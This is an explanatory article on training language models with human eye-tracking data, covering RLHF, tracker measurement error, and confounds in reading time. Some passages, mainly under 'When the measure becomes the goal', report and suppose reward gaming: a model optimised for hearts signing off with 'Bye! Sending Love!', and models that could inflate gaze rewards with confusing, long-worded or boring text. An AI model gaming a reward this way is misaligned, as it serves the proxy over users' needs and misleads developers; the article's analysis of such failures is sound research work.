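# Human gaze as a training signal for AI, and how optimisation can corrupt it

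## Eye tracking and learning from human feedback

Eye tracking records eye movements, today mostly with a video camera, to establish where a person looks, in what order and for how long. Psychologists have studied eye movements for more than a century, and marketing researchers, usability testers and mapmakers have since adopted the method. In the past few years, some research groups have also tried using it to train artificial intelligence, mainly large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers already train LLMs on human judgements, such as which of two answers a person prefers. The groups using eye tracking hope to learn things from how a person reads an answer that they can't learn from the person's judgement alone.

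### What an eye tracker measures in reading

When people read, their eyes rest on one spot, jump, and rest again. The rests are called fixations and the jumps saccades (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*). When adults read English, a typical fixation lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds (ms) and a saccade spans seven to nine letters, according to *Guiding the Gaze*, a study of eye movements in reading. The review *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* reports that about 10 to 15 per cent of saccades go backwards, and that readers fixate only about 70 per cent of the words and skip the rest. *The impact of amblyopia, reduced viewing conditions and binocular vision on reading* notes that readers pick up no useful visual information during a saccade. Researchers therefore mostly count and time fixations,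 when the eye is nearly still and readers take in the text.

A recording starts out as a list of screen positions. To connect these with content, a researcher marks regions of the screen, such as a picture, a paragraph or a single word, as areas of interest and assigns each fixation to the area it falls in. The total time the eyes rest on an area is its gaze dwell time. Definitions vary in the details. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* (Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2025), a guide for newcomers, cites an industrial standard that also counts the saccade leading into the area. Gaze dwell time differs from time on page, which a website can log without an eye tracker and which keeps running when the visitor looks away.

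For text, the usual area of interest is the word, and four measures are common. They are easiest to explain with a single reading. Timkey and colleagues discuss the sentence "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion," which confuses people. Up to "dog", the hiker seems to have found a missing animal, and only at "was" does the reader learn that the hiker has found something out about it. Suppose one reader skips "The" and fixates "hiker" for 210 ms, "found" for 220, "dog" for 230 and "was" for 260 (these durations, and those that follow, are invented but ordinary). The sentence no longer makes sense, and the reader's eyes jump back to "found" (190), then move on to "dog" (200), "was" (180), "delightful" (250) and "companion" (240).

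| Word | First fixation duration (ms) | Go-past time (ms) | Total reading time (ms) | Number of fixations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hiker | 210 | 210 | 210 | 1 |
| found | 220 | 220 | 410 | 2 |
| dog | 230 | 230 | 430 | 2 |
| was | 260 | 830 | 440 | 2 |
| delightful | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1 |
| companion | 240 | 240 | 240 | 1 |

First fixation duration is the length of the first fixation on a word, and the number of fixations includes those on later visits. Total reading time is the sum of all fixation durations on the word. Go-past time is the sum of all fixation durations from when the eyes first land on a word until they move past it to the right, including time spent back on earlier words. For "was", go-past time is 260 + 190 + 200 + 180 = 830 ms, although the eyes spent only 440 ms on the word itself. These definitions match those in *The Copenhagen Corpus of Eye Tracking Recordings from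 Natural Reading* (2022), a collection of recordings from readers of Danish.

The gaze dwell time on the whole sentence is 1,980 ms, the sum of the total reading times. The average per word depends on how skipped words are treated. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) counts them as zero, which would give 220 ms here. Leaving out the three skipped words gives 330 ms. Timkey and colleagues compute a version of go-past time only where the reader's first pass over a word ends in a backward jump, and under that rule "was" is the only word in the table with a value. Two papers can therefore report quite different figures for the same behaviour.

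### How a model learns from pairs of answers

An LLM first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but does not ensure that it gives the answers people want. The common remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, training a reward model on it, and using the reward model to train the LLM.

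The feedback usually consists of pairs. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it puts out a single number, a score, for a prompt and an answer. Nobody tells it what the right score is. It has only the choices to go on, and a formula that turns two scores into a predicted choice. The formula goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

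$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, then e³ is about 20.1 and e² about 7.4. Dividing 20.1 by their sum, 27.5, gives 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 per cent of people would choose A. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. Because the prediction depends only on the difference, a score has meaning only relative to another, and scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73 per cent.

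Training then penalises the reward model for each human choice to which it assigned a low probability. In their 2025 conference slides, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues write the penalty as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the answer the person chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Over many thousands of pairs, small adjustments that lower the total penalty push the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones. The reward model can then score answers that no person has judged.

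In reinforcement learning, the LLM writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure changes the LLM to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers often add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It trains the LLM directly on the pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one. DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces the score with how much more likely an answer has become than it was under the starting model.

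The choice between reinforcement learning and plain DPO matters when the training signal is doubtful. In reinforcement learning, the LLM keeps producing new answers and the reward model keeps scoring them, so training can drift towards whatever kind of answer the reward model overrates. Plain DPO learns from a fixed list of pairs, though it is still only as good as the labels on that list. Those labels can come from a person's stated choice, a reward model, or a rule about where people looked.

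### Why developers want feedback that nobody has to give

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person states, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which a developer infers a judgement, such as copying an answer, scrolling back or lingering over a paragraph.

Users rarely give explicit feedback. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 developers at Google using a coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on each response. The developers pressed a button on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent. Nam and colleagues attribute this to people having little reason to interrupt their work. At Meta, users can leave a heart on a chatbot's message, and in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found hearts on roughly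 0.1 per cent of messages. They class the heart as implicit feedback, but a person who presses it is stating approval. The hearts are also an unrepresentative sample, since they cluster in a few kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the chatbot, and often serve as a friendly goodbye.

Some services do better. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes a public chatbot that received thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from 31 per cent of its users in 2022. Still, they rated fewer than one in twenty of its messages.

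Developers pay for ratings, but the cost adds up. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) spent $270 on a small check for *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, in which crowdworkers judged one model's answers to 30 prompts. Any rating is also a single verdict on a whole answer. Someone who gives a 400-word answer a thumbs-down may have disliked the tone throughout, or one wrong date in the third paragraph. Gaze looks attractive here because the recording has a value for each word.

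Implicit feedback such as copying can be ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models whether a user copies an answer as Y = Y* × T, where Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, T is 1 if the user is inclined to copy it, and Y is 1 if the user copies it. The developer sees only Y, which is 0 if the user dislikes the answer, but also if they like it and have no use for a copy. People copy good answers to factual questions into their notes but rarely copy anything from a casual chat, however much they enjoy it. If a developer treats every uncopied answer as bad, the reward model will learn to give good conversational answers low scores.

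Gaze avoids part of this problem, because anyone who reads an answer moves their eyes over it, whether or not they would give feedback. This mostly resolves the missing feedback that concerns Wang and colleagues. Eye tracking provides a number for every word, but that number is hard to interpret.

### Three places for gaze in training

A reward model used to train an AI system can take gaze data as an input. It receives the text along with measurements of how someone read it, and still learns to predict which answer people say they prefer. Chang and colleagues did this with features from mouse and eye movements. Because the model is trained to predict stated preferences, it can learn to count lingering against an answer if people in the data linger over answers they go on to reject.

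Developers can also use gaze itself as the reward. An answer then scores well because people looked at it for longer, or for less time if the aim is easy reading, and no stated preference corrects the measure. This can also happen less openly, since any training score that depends on gaze is a gaze reward. A reward model that takes gaze as an input produces one to the extent that gaze affects its score.

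The third use of gaze is to guide where a model should attend. Language and image models give more weight to some parts of their input than to others, and researchers can train this weighting to resemble the pattern of human fixations on the same material. Chang and colleagues list several such projects, including one that uses programmers' gaze to set how much each piece of code counts in training. This approach does not reward the model for producing things that people look at.

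In each of these places, the gaze may be recorded from a real person looking at the content or predicted by a second model, which estimates from the text alone how long a reader would spend on each word. GazeReward, the system of Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, uses predicted gaze because recorded gaze is in short supply. *OneStop* (Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues, 2025) was larger than all earlier public collections of its kind combined, yet it contains only 152 hours of recordings from 360 native English speakers. A prediction model can annotate any text in moments without a reader.

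### When the measure becomes the goal

Chang and colleagues chose their features because they believed that people who like an answer tend to spend longer on it and read it to the end. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues go too far when they write that eye tracking, unlike questionnaires and annotation, does not suffer from human biases. Hooge and colleagues warn newcomers that people also look longer at things that are hard to see or understand, so a long look need not signal appreciation.

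The reader needed 830 ms to get past "was" in the sentence about the hiker's dog because the sentence didn't make its structure clear. Adding "that", as in "The hiker found that the dog was a delightful companion", removes the ambiguity. Timkey and colleagues describe it as a consistent finding that readers spend longer on the disambiguating word, here "was", when "that" is missing. An LLM whose reward grew with reading time would gain by leaving "that" out.

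Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure. The measure is the proxy and the goal is the target. Gaming means raising the proxy in ways that do not raise the target, whether or not the system intends to. Han and colleagues saw this when they optimised a model too strongly for hearts. It began ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", which can attract hearts but does not help users with their questions.

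A gaze measure can rise without anyone pressing a button, and a writer can slow a reader down in many ways. When does looking longer mean that something is better, and is this still true once developers train a system to make people look longer?

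## How a camera image becomes a fixation and a dwell time

In the example about the hiker's dog, the reader spent 440 ms looking at the word "was". An eye tracker that takes 250 pictures a second would record this as about 110 pictures of an eye, none of which shows a word. Software has to work out where the eye was pointing in each picture, group the results into fixations, match the fixations to words and add up the durations. Each step can introduce errors, which end up in any reward based on the dwell time.

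### From the eye to the screen

Laboratory eye trackers combine an infrared lamp with an infrared camera and typically take 100 to 1,000 pictures a second, according to *Comparing effect latencies in the visual world paradigm*. The light makes the pupil stand out and leaves a small bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves in the picture and the reflection barely moves, but when the head shifts a little, both move together. The software therefore measures the offset from the reflection to the centre of the pupil, which depends mostly on where the eye is pointing.

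Calibration links this offset to a place on the screen. The person looks at a series of dots, and the software fits a formula that relates the offset at each dot to the dot's known position. The software then uses this formula to turn each picture into a gaze sample, which consists of a time, a horizontal coordinate and a vertical coordinate. Researchers usually check the result by showing more dots, which is called validation. The distance between a dot and the recorded gaze is the tracker's inaccuracy, and the jitter in the samples while the eye holds still is its imprecision. Researchers give both in degrees of visual angle, and one degree covers about 1.05 cm on a screen 60 cm away.

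Calibration only works if people look at the dots. Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*, report that newcomers may need a few attempts, because they look away too soon or get distracted. Even after a good calibration, a head movement or a change in pupil size can shift the recorded gaze while the person is still looking at the same spot. The pupil widens in the dark and narrows in bright light.

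A webcam has no infrared lamp, so there may be no steady reflection to measure from. Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues (2026) explain in *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading* that the software probably has to rely on the position of the pupil relative to the rest of the face, using whatever light is in the room. Chang and colleagues used WebGazer, a free browser program that uses regression to learn from examples how images of the eyes correspond to screen positions. It collects its examples by assuming that people look where they click or move the mouse. Serrano-Carot and colleagues consider this assumption a poor fit for reading, because readers use the mouse little. It may also complicate the comparison of gaze and mouse movements in IFLLM, Chang and colleagues' dataset, because if WebGazer kept adjusting itself while people read, their use of the mouse partly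 determined the recorded gaze.

### From samples to fixations

Nothing in the stream of samples marks where a fixation begins or ends. The dispersion-threshold algorithm (I-DT), which goes back to Salvucci and Goldberg (2000), in *Identifying fixations and saccades in eye-tracking protocols*, looks for stretches in which the samples stay close together. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) used it in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, with a maximum dispersion of 1.0°, a minimum duration of 100 ms and a tracker that took 250 samples a second, or one every 4 ms. With these settings, the usual version of the algorithm runs as follows:

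1. Take the first 25 samples, which cover 100 ms.
2. Compute their dispersion: (largest x − smallest x) + (largest y − smallest y).
3. If the dispersion is above 1.0°, drop the earliest sample, add the next one and go back to step 2.
4. If it is 1.0° or less, keep adding samples until the next one would push it above 1.0°.
5. Record a fixation. Its position is the average position of the samples, and its duration is their number times 4 ms.
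6. Start again with the next 25 samples.

The threshold affects how many fixations come out. Suppose that a reader's eyes rest on one spot for 160 ms, move 0.6° to the right and rest for 200 ms, then move another 3° and rest for 240 ms. During each rest, jitter spreads the samples over 0.2° horizontally and 0.1° vertically in every 100 ms window, which gives a dispersion of 0.3°. The first two rests together have a dispersion of 0.9°, because the horizontal range grows to 0.8°. If we ignore the few milliseconds the eyes spend in motion, I-DT gives these results:

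| Maximum dispersion | Fixations found | Durations (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2° | 0 | none |
| 0.5° | 3 | 160, 200, 240 |
| 1.0° | 2 | 360, 240 |

At 1.0°, the algorithm merges the first two rests into one long fixation at a point between them. If the two spots belong to different words, one word may be credited with all 360 ms and the other with none. At 0.2°, the jitter alone exceeds the threshold, so the algorithm detects no fixations. Mulligan (2018) points out that a threshold is hard to choose when the distance between neighbouring fixations is about the size of the tracker's noise. Blignaut and Beelders (2009) analysed 31 participants in *The Effect of Fixational Eye Movements on Fixation Identification* and found that some hold their gaze much steadier than others, which changes the optimal threshold. A developer who applies one threshold to everybody will therefore measure some users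 more accurately than others.

The velocity-threshold method (I-VT) detects the jumps instead. It computes how fast the gaze moves between samples, labels anything above a set speed as a saccade and treats everything else as fixations. *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference*, a 2026 study of chatbot layouts, used a threshold of 30° a second, merged neighbouring fixations less than 75 ms and 0.5° apart, and discarded fixations shorter than 60 ms. In the invented recording, the eyes cover 0.6° in 20 ms, an average of exactly 30° a second, so I-VT with that threshold might or might not separate the two rests that I-DT merged. Jitter is a problem here too, because a flicker of 0.2° between two samples 4 ms apart amounts to 50° a second. Programs usually smooth the data to keep such flickers from counting as saccades.

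Some programs also cap the length of a fixation. The webcam service in *Visual Harmony and Complexity Shape Subjective Judgments More than Detectable Overt Attention* (2026) capped fixations at 400 ms, which cuts short or splits any that last longer. According to the study, these longer fixations are more likely when people find something difficult, so the cap can hide some of the difficulty.

Serrano-Carot and colleagues show how much the equipment matters at this stage. In their first experiment, a laboratory tracker, the EyeLink 1000 Plus, and a webcam recorded the same eye movements as 42 people read sentences. The researchers reduced the EyeLink data to the webcam's sampling rate and ran the same velocity-based algorithm on both recordings. It found 43,796 fixations in the EyeLink data and 32,868 in the webcam data, a quarter fewer. For the rarer of the words studied, the mean total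 reading time was 342 ms in the EyeLink data and 559 ms in the webcam data. Readers appeared to skip these words on their first pass 18 per cent of the time in the EyeLink data and 53 per cent in the webcam data.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with people at home, whose webcams delivered about 26 samples a second, the algorithm's usual setting produced too few fixations, all far too long. They halved its detection threshold to get durations closer to the laboratory ones. This is a sensible fix, but part of the agreement therefore comes from the researchers' choice of setting.

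### From fixations to words

The software now assigns each fixation to an area of interest, and an error in degrees becomes an error in content. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured an average inaccuracy of 0.76° at a viewing distance of about 60 cm. On the screen, this is

$$60 \text{ cm} \times \tan(0.76°) \approx 0.8 \text{ cm}$$

Their areas of interest were two large images and a text prompt, so an error of 0.8 cm rarely matters. It matters more when gaze has to be matched to individual words. Serrano-Carot and colleagues give 0.34° as the width of a letter in 20-point Courier New at this distance, so the error of 0.76° spans a little over two letters. If the reader is looking near the end of a word, the software can assign the fixation to the next word. If the error is vertical and the lines are close together, it can assign the fixation to the wrong line.

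Researchers can compensate for tracker error by making the areas larger. Niehorster and colleagues describe a study of eye contact in which the wearable trackers were off by 1.73° to 3.37°, while the partner's eyes and mouth were less than 3° apart, so the researchers counted a look anywhere on the face as eye contact. Developers can't enlarge the areas this way if they want a separate value for every word.

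Accuracy depends on the set-up as well as the device. *Evaluation of the Wearable Eye Tracker Pupil Labs Neon* (2026) tested a Tobii Pro Fusion, the model that Papadopoulos and colleagues used, and found an average error more than 50% larger than theirs. In *Systematic Performance Evaluation of WebGazer Webcam-Based Eye Tracking*, Psarra, Krassanakis and Kesidis (2026) tested a 2016 version of WebGazer on 20 people. Even with 18 calibration dots, the most they tried, the average error was about 7.6 cm on a laptop screen 18 cm tall. They allowed only one click per dot, so more thorough calibration might reduce the error.

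| Tracker | Mean error | Distance on a screen 60 cm away | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyeLink 1000 Plus, head on a chinrest | 0.46° | 0.5 cm | Serrano-Carot and colleagues |
| Tobii Pro Fusion, no chinrest | 0.76° | 0.8 cm | Papadopoulos and colleagues |
| Tobii Pro Fusion, white and black backgrounds | 1.23° | 1.3 cm | *Evaluation of the Wearable Eye Tracker Pupil Labs Neon* |
| Pupil Labs Neon, a wearable tracker, same test | 1.41° | 1.5 cm | *Evaluation of the Wearable Eye Tracker Pupil Labs Neon* |
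| Webcam with Labvanced, a commercial platform | 1.45° | 1.5 cm | earlier test, cited by Serrano-Carot and colleagues |
| Webcam with WebGazer, developers' own figure | 4.17° | 4.4 cm | cited by Serrano-Carot and colleagues |
| Webcam with WebGazer, 2016 version | 9.8° to 13.7° | 10.4 to 14.7 cm | Psarra and colleagues |

An error of 4.17° spans more than 12 letters of ordinary text. Serrano-Carot and colleagues calculate that compensating with larger type would limit each line to about 18 characters, or three to four words. Even with Labvanced, they needed letters so large that a 12-word sentence took up three or four lines. A chatbot's answer in type that size would fill many screens.

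Recorded gaze also tends to slide up or down relative to the text during a session, which researchers call vertical drift. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the gaze of people judging LLM answers. Participants looked at a cross before each answer, and the researchers shifted the fixations that followed by the error measured there. They kept the shift only if it reduced the average distance between fixations and their nearest words. This is a weak check in dense text, because a gaze recorded exactly one line too low also lands on a word.

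They added a rule to correct the remaining drift. If a fixation seems to land to the right of the previous fixation but on a different line, the software moves it onto the previous fixation's line. This makes sense for someone who reads steadily from left to right. But if a reader gets confused at the start of a line and looks back at the end of the line above, their gaze moves up and to the right, and the rule would erase that sign of difficulty.

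Dwell times leave out any looking that the tracker missed. Niehorster and colleagues write that people blink up to about 20 times a minute, for 150 to 400 ms at a time, and that blinks alone can remove up to about 10 per cent of the data. The dwell time lost can be longer than the blink itself. Suppose a reader looks at a word for 400 ms, but 90 ms in, blinks for 160 ms. This leaves pieces of 90 ms and 150 ms. An algorithm with a minimum duration of 100 ms discards the shorter piece, so the word's dwell time is 150 ms instead of 400. Some programs fill in short gaps, but often only gaps shorter than a blink. The webcam service with the 400 ms cap fills gaps of up to 50 ms.

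### Random and systematic error

Random error scatters the recorded gaze in all directions. If a reader spends 400 ms on one word and 200 ms on its neighbour, and the software credits a random fifth of each word's time to the other, the recorded times are 360 and 240 ms. The difference shrinks from 200 to 120 ms, but the first word still has the longer time, and with enough readers the difference will be clear. More data also helped Serrano-Carot and colleagues confirm the well-established finding that people look longer at rare words. In their first experiment, the webcam data on one target word per sentence were too noisy to show the effect. It was clear when they included nearly every word. Random error weakens a gaze reward, but developers can partly make up for it by collecting more data.

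More data does not reduce systematic error, which shifts the recorded gaze the same way every time. In the same experiment, the webcam's estimates of vertical gaze position were off by 3.5° on average, or about 5 cm at the participants' viewing distance. The error was mostly in one direction and was largest in the top third of the screen. If the same happened with chatbot answers, the opening lines would regularly gain or lose dwell time regardless of their content. In a second experiment, with a laptop and only two widely separated lines of text, the average vertical error was just 0.35°. A developer who changed the layout could therefore also change which parts of an answer seemed to hold attention.

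Background colour also affects accuracy. In the comparison of the Tobii Pro Fusion with the Pupil Labs Neon, the Neon was more accurate on white (1.20° against 1.35°) and the Tobii on black (1.10° against 1.63°). Tracking errors may therefore differ between people who read in dark mode and people who don't.

Developers can deal with some of this by randomising. Papadopoulos and colleagues showed each image on the left or the right at random, so an error that favours one side of the screen does not consistently favour one image. But randomising can't remove errors that depend on a person's face. Niehorster and colleagues mention that nose size affects how wearable trackers sit and how much they slip, which can make data quality differ between ethnic groups. They also warn that a difference in data quality can look like a difference in behaviour. Infants' recordings contain more jitter and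 gaps than those of older children, so measured fixation durations could change with age even if the children's eye movements did not.

Studies commonly handle poor recordings by excluding people. Serrano-Carot and colleagues excluded anyone who needed glasses from their first experiment, because glasses interfered with the webcam recording. Chang and colleagues required a WebGazer accuracy score of at least 70 per cent, then set minimums for how much of a worker's recorded gaze fell on the answers and what share of the characters the worker viewed. After also checking the workers' written summaries by hand, they kept 59 of 83 workers. The gaze tests can exclude workers who skim as well as those with bad webcams, and people who skim may well prefer shorter answers.

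Exclusions like these can reverse what a reward model learns. Suppose 100 people choose between answer A, which has short paragraphs, and answer B, which has long ones. Of the 40 who wear glasses, 32 prefer A, as do 24 of the other 60. Overall, 56 per cent prefer A, and a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula would score A about 0.24 above B. Without the glasses wearers, only 40 per cent prefer A, and the model would score it about 0.41 below B. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever people whose eyes are hard to track also have different preferences. Recruiting replacements, as Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did for two participants with poor recordings, doesn't solve it if the replacements are people whose eyes are easy to track.

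## What a long look can mean

Even if an eye tracker recorded without error how long each reader looked at each word, a developer would still have to decide what those times meant. A reader may stay on a word because it is interesting or long, because the sentence has stopped making sense, or because their mind has wandered.

### The eye-mind assumption

In 1980 the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed a theory of reading with two assumptions. The eye-mind assumption is that readers keep their eyes on a word for as long as they are processing it. The immediacy assumption is that they try to interpret each word as soon as they reach it, instead of waiting for the words that follow. If both hold, the time a reader spends looking at a word measures how much mental work the word takes. It doesn't measure whether the reader likes the word, so a developer who rewards long looks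 also needs an argument that text is better when it takes more work to read.

Just and Carpenter recorded 14 people reading texts of about 150 words. Word properties such as syllable count and rarity accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the average time readers spent on each word. Kliegl, Olson and Davidson (1982), in *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes*, doubted that this figure reflected mental work alone. Kliegl had simulated readers who understood nothing by placing fixations semi-randomly on a text, with jumps of realistic length. Long words still received more time because they are bigger targets. The correlation between word length and time was 0.47 when he averaged two simulated readers and 0.77 when he averaged eight. Averaged gaze data can therefore show a strong pattern even when no one is thinking about the text.

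Other evidence does support a link between gaze and thought. In the experiment *Reading Disappearing Text*, each word vanished 60 ms after the reader's eyes landed on it. Readers still looked longer at the spot where the word had been when it was rare than when it was common. The word was no longer visible, so the extra time must have come from working it out.

The link between gaze and attention is looser than the assumption requires, because people can attend to something without looking at it, which psychologists call covert attention. Rayner (2009), in *Eye movements and attention in reading, scene perception, and visual search*, argues that in complex tasks such as reading, attention and gaze are mostly in the same place, except that attention moves to the next target shortly before the eyes do. Readers of English take in useful information up to 14 or 15 characters to the right of where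 they are looking, and a valid preview of the next word saves them 30 to 50 ms when they reach it. Processing of a word can also continue into the next fixation. The time spent on a word therefore partly reflects the processing of its neighbours, and a reward that scores each word separately will give some of the credit or blame to the wrong one. Readers also process many of the short words they skip, although the recorded time for these words is zero.

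Mind-wandering is a more serious problem, because readers' eyes can keep moving over the text after their attention has drifted. Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler (2010), in *Eye Movements During Mindless Reading*, had four students read all of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* over 12 to 15 one-hour sessions while an eye tracker recorded their eye movements. The students pressed a key whenever they noticed they had zoned out, and every few minutes the computer asked whether they were zoning out just then. They said yes to about 9 per cent of these prompts, although they answered 81 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly.

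Reichle and colleagues studied four readers, whose fixations were longer before they reported zoning out than during normal reading, and depended less on how long or rare the words were. In some of the intervals examined, these differences appeared as early as two minutes before the report. The sample is very small, but the result contradicts the idea that a longer look means more engagement. If it holds generally, a system rewarded for long fixations could earn some of its reward by boring people.

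### What else lengthens a look

A confound is anything other than the target that changes a gaze measure. For text, the best-documented confounds are properties of the words. Just and Carpenter estimated that each additional syllable added 52 ms and each step on a logarithmic scale of rarity added another 53 ms. By the syllable estimate alone, a reader would spend about 104 ms longer on "utilise" than on "use".

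These estimates are hard to trust individually, because long words also tend to be rare. In Kliegl and colleagues' own experiment, six people read the opening of Camus's novel *The Plague*. The number of syllables explained 32 per cent of the variation in time per word, and rarity then added 12 percentage points. With rarity entered first, it explained 33 per cent and syllables added 5 points. Both matter, but it isn't possible to tell from these data how much each contributes.

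Length also affects whether people look at a word at all. According to Rayner, readers fixate words of two or three letters only about a quarter of the time and words of eight letters or more almost always. Readers also spend less time on predictable words, and often skip them if they are short. An LLM could therefore raise the dwell time on its text by replacing plain, expected words with long, surprising ones.

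People also look longer at text that contains errors or confuses them. *AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger, 2025) reviews experiments in which readers made longer fixations and jumped back more often when sentences were ungrammatical or implausible. A grammatical error, such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject, tends to affect the first fixation. A sentence that is grammatical but makes no sense mostly affects later measures such as total reading time. Bondar and colleagues use these signs to help a model tell good sentences from bad ones, so in their work extra reading time often indicates the worse sentence.

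Readers with the same dwell time can also differ in how well they have understood a text. *What eye movements reveal about later comprehension of long connected texts* used data from three studies, with 104, 130 and 147 readers. People who made more but shorter fixations did better on comprehension questions about half an hour later. One reader might make 100 fixations of 200 ms and another 80 of 250 ms. Both have a dwell time of 20 seconds, but the study's models would predict better comprehension for the first. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.36 and 0.38, so eye movements accounted for only about 14 per cent of the differences in comprehension.

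Font and layout can change how long people look at the same words. Rayner reports that fonts that are harder to read lengthen fixations, and that the first and last fixations on a line usually fall five to seven letters in from its ends. Words at the edges of a column can therefore get less viewing time because of where the line breaks. In pictures, people readily look at faces, the middle of the screen and anything that stands out from its surroundings in colour or brightness, which researchers call visual salience. An image generator could attract looks by adding a bright red object or a face in the background, whether or not the user asked for one.

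Threat and novelty attract looks too. Drivers stare at accidents they would rather not have seen. To test whether a baby can tell two pictures apart, psychologists show it one repeatedly until it looks away sooner, then switch to the other. If the baby looks longer again, they conclude that it can tell the difference, without assuming that it prefers the second picture. A new kind of chatbot answer might also get extra attention for its first few weeks just because it is new.

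The viewer's task changes the basic rhythm of the eyes. Rayner gives these typical ranges for the average fixation:

| Task | Average fixation (ms) |
|---|---|
| Reading silently | 225–250 |
| Reading aloud | 275–325 |
| Looking at a scene | 260–330 |
| Searching for something | 180–275 |

Someone who searches an answer for a date looks at it differently from someone who reads it for pleasure, and a developer who records only the gaze can't tell which the person was doing. People also make fewer fixations when they reread a passage, so an answer that repeats familiar material may get less time even if it is just as useful.

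Readers also differ. Beginners, people with dyslexia and less skilled readers make longer fixations and go back more often, and older adults read more slowly than students. *Eye fixations predict reading comprehension* (1990) compared university students who were highly skilled readers with less skilled ones, and found that fixation duration predicted comprehension even in this fairly select group. A look that is long for one person may therefore be ordinary for another. Comparing each reader with their own average helps, but the average has to come from similar material. Rayner cites an experiment in which how long people fixated when reading did not correlate with how long they fixated when looking at scenes or searching.

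Some researchers use pupil size alongside dwell time, because pupils widen with mental effort and excitement. But pupils also narrow in bright light, which can easily hide the widening. When someone looks from a night scene to a snowy landscape, their pupils will shrink, however exciting the landscape is. A reward for wide pupils would favour dark pictures, and chatbot users in dark mode would seem more engaged than users in light mode. Researchers can compare things of equal brightness, but this is difficult with pictures, because the brightness at the centre of gaze changes with every fixation.

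### Reading times for preferred and rejected answers

The OASST-ETC dataset of Lopez-Cardona and colleagues shows how several of these confounds combine when people judge chatbot-style answers. The answers come from OpenAssistant Conversations (OASST1), a public collection in which volunteers wrote and ranked replies to prompts. The researchers chose 360 prompts and, for each, two answers that the volunteers had ranked far apart. They divided the prompts into eight sets of 45 and gave each set to three of their 24 readers. Each reader judged 30 prompts and could skip the other 15 if they didn't know enough about the subject.

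The readers read a prompt, then saw two answers one at a time, rating each after reading it. They compared the two directly only at the last step, when they said which they preferred.

Readers spent more time per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones (d = −0.20). Here d is the average difference between preferred and rejected answers divided by the standard deviation of those differences, and it is negative when the preferred answers have the lower value. Readers' first fixations were also longer on rejected answers (d = −0.18), and they made more fixations per word (d = −0.17). These effects are small. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of −0.20 means that the rejected answer had the higher time per word in about 58 of every 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance.

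The preferred answers were also much longer, with d = 3.37 for the number of words. This figure cannot be compared directly with the d for reading time, which is about 17 times smaller. The researchers calculated the difference in reading time across 326 pairs of answers, but calculated the difference in length across 24 readers, after averaging over the 30 pairs that each had judged. Averaging removes most of the variation between pairs, which makes d larger. Dividing by the square root of 30 roughly corrects for this and gives about 0.6 for a single pair. By this estimate, a rule that always picked the longer answer would agree with the labels in roughly 73 of 100 pairs, which is better than reading time does, and it would not need an eye tracker.

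Word length does not explain why rejected answers took more time per word. The preferred answers had slightly longer words (d = 0.63), and longer words took more time, so word length should have had the opposite effect. The length of the whole answer is a more likely explanation. People may read faster towards the end of a long answer, which would lower its time per word whatever its quality. Preferred answers may also have been easier to follow, and the averages can't separate these two explanations.

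Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept the preference labels from OASST1 because developers who train on this collection would use them and because it makes studies easier to compare. These labels matched the choices of the study's own readers in only 58 per cent of trials. In one group of three readers, the match was 42 per cent, worse than chance. The study therefore mostly shows how people read answers that other people preferred.

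A rough calculation suggests that the readers' own preferences did not drive the result. Suppose gaze depended only on which answer the reader liked. The label would match the reader's choice in 58 of 100 trials and contradict it in 42, so the trials would largely cancel out and leave 16 per cent of the true difference. To produce a d of −0.20 by label, the difference by the reader's own choice would have to be about six times as large, or −1.25. More likely, something in the wording or content of the rejected answers slowed readers down whether they liked the answer or not.

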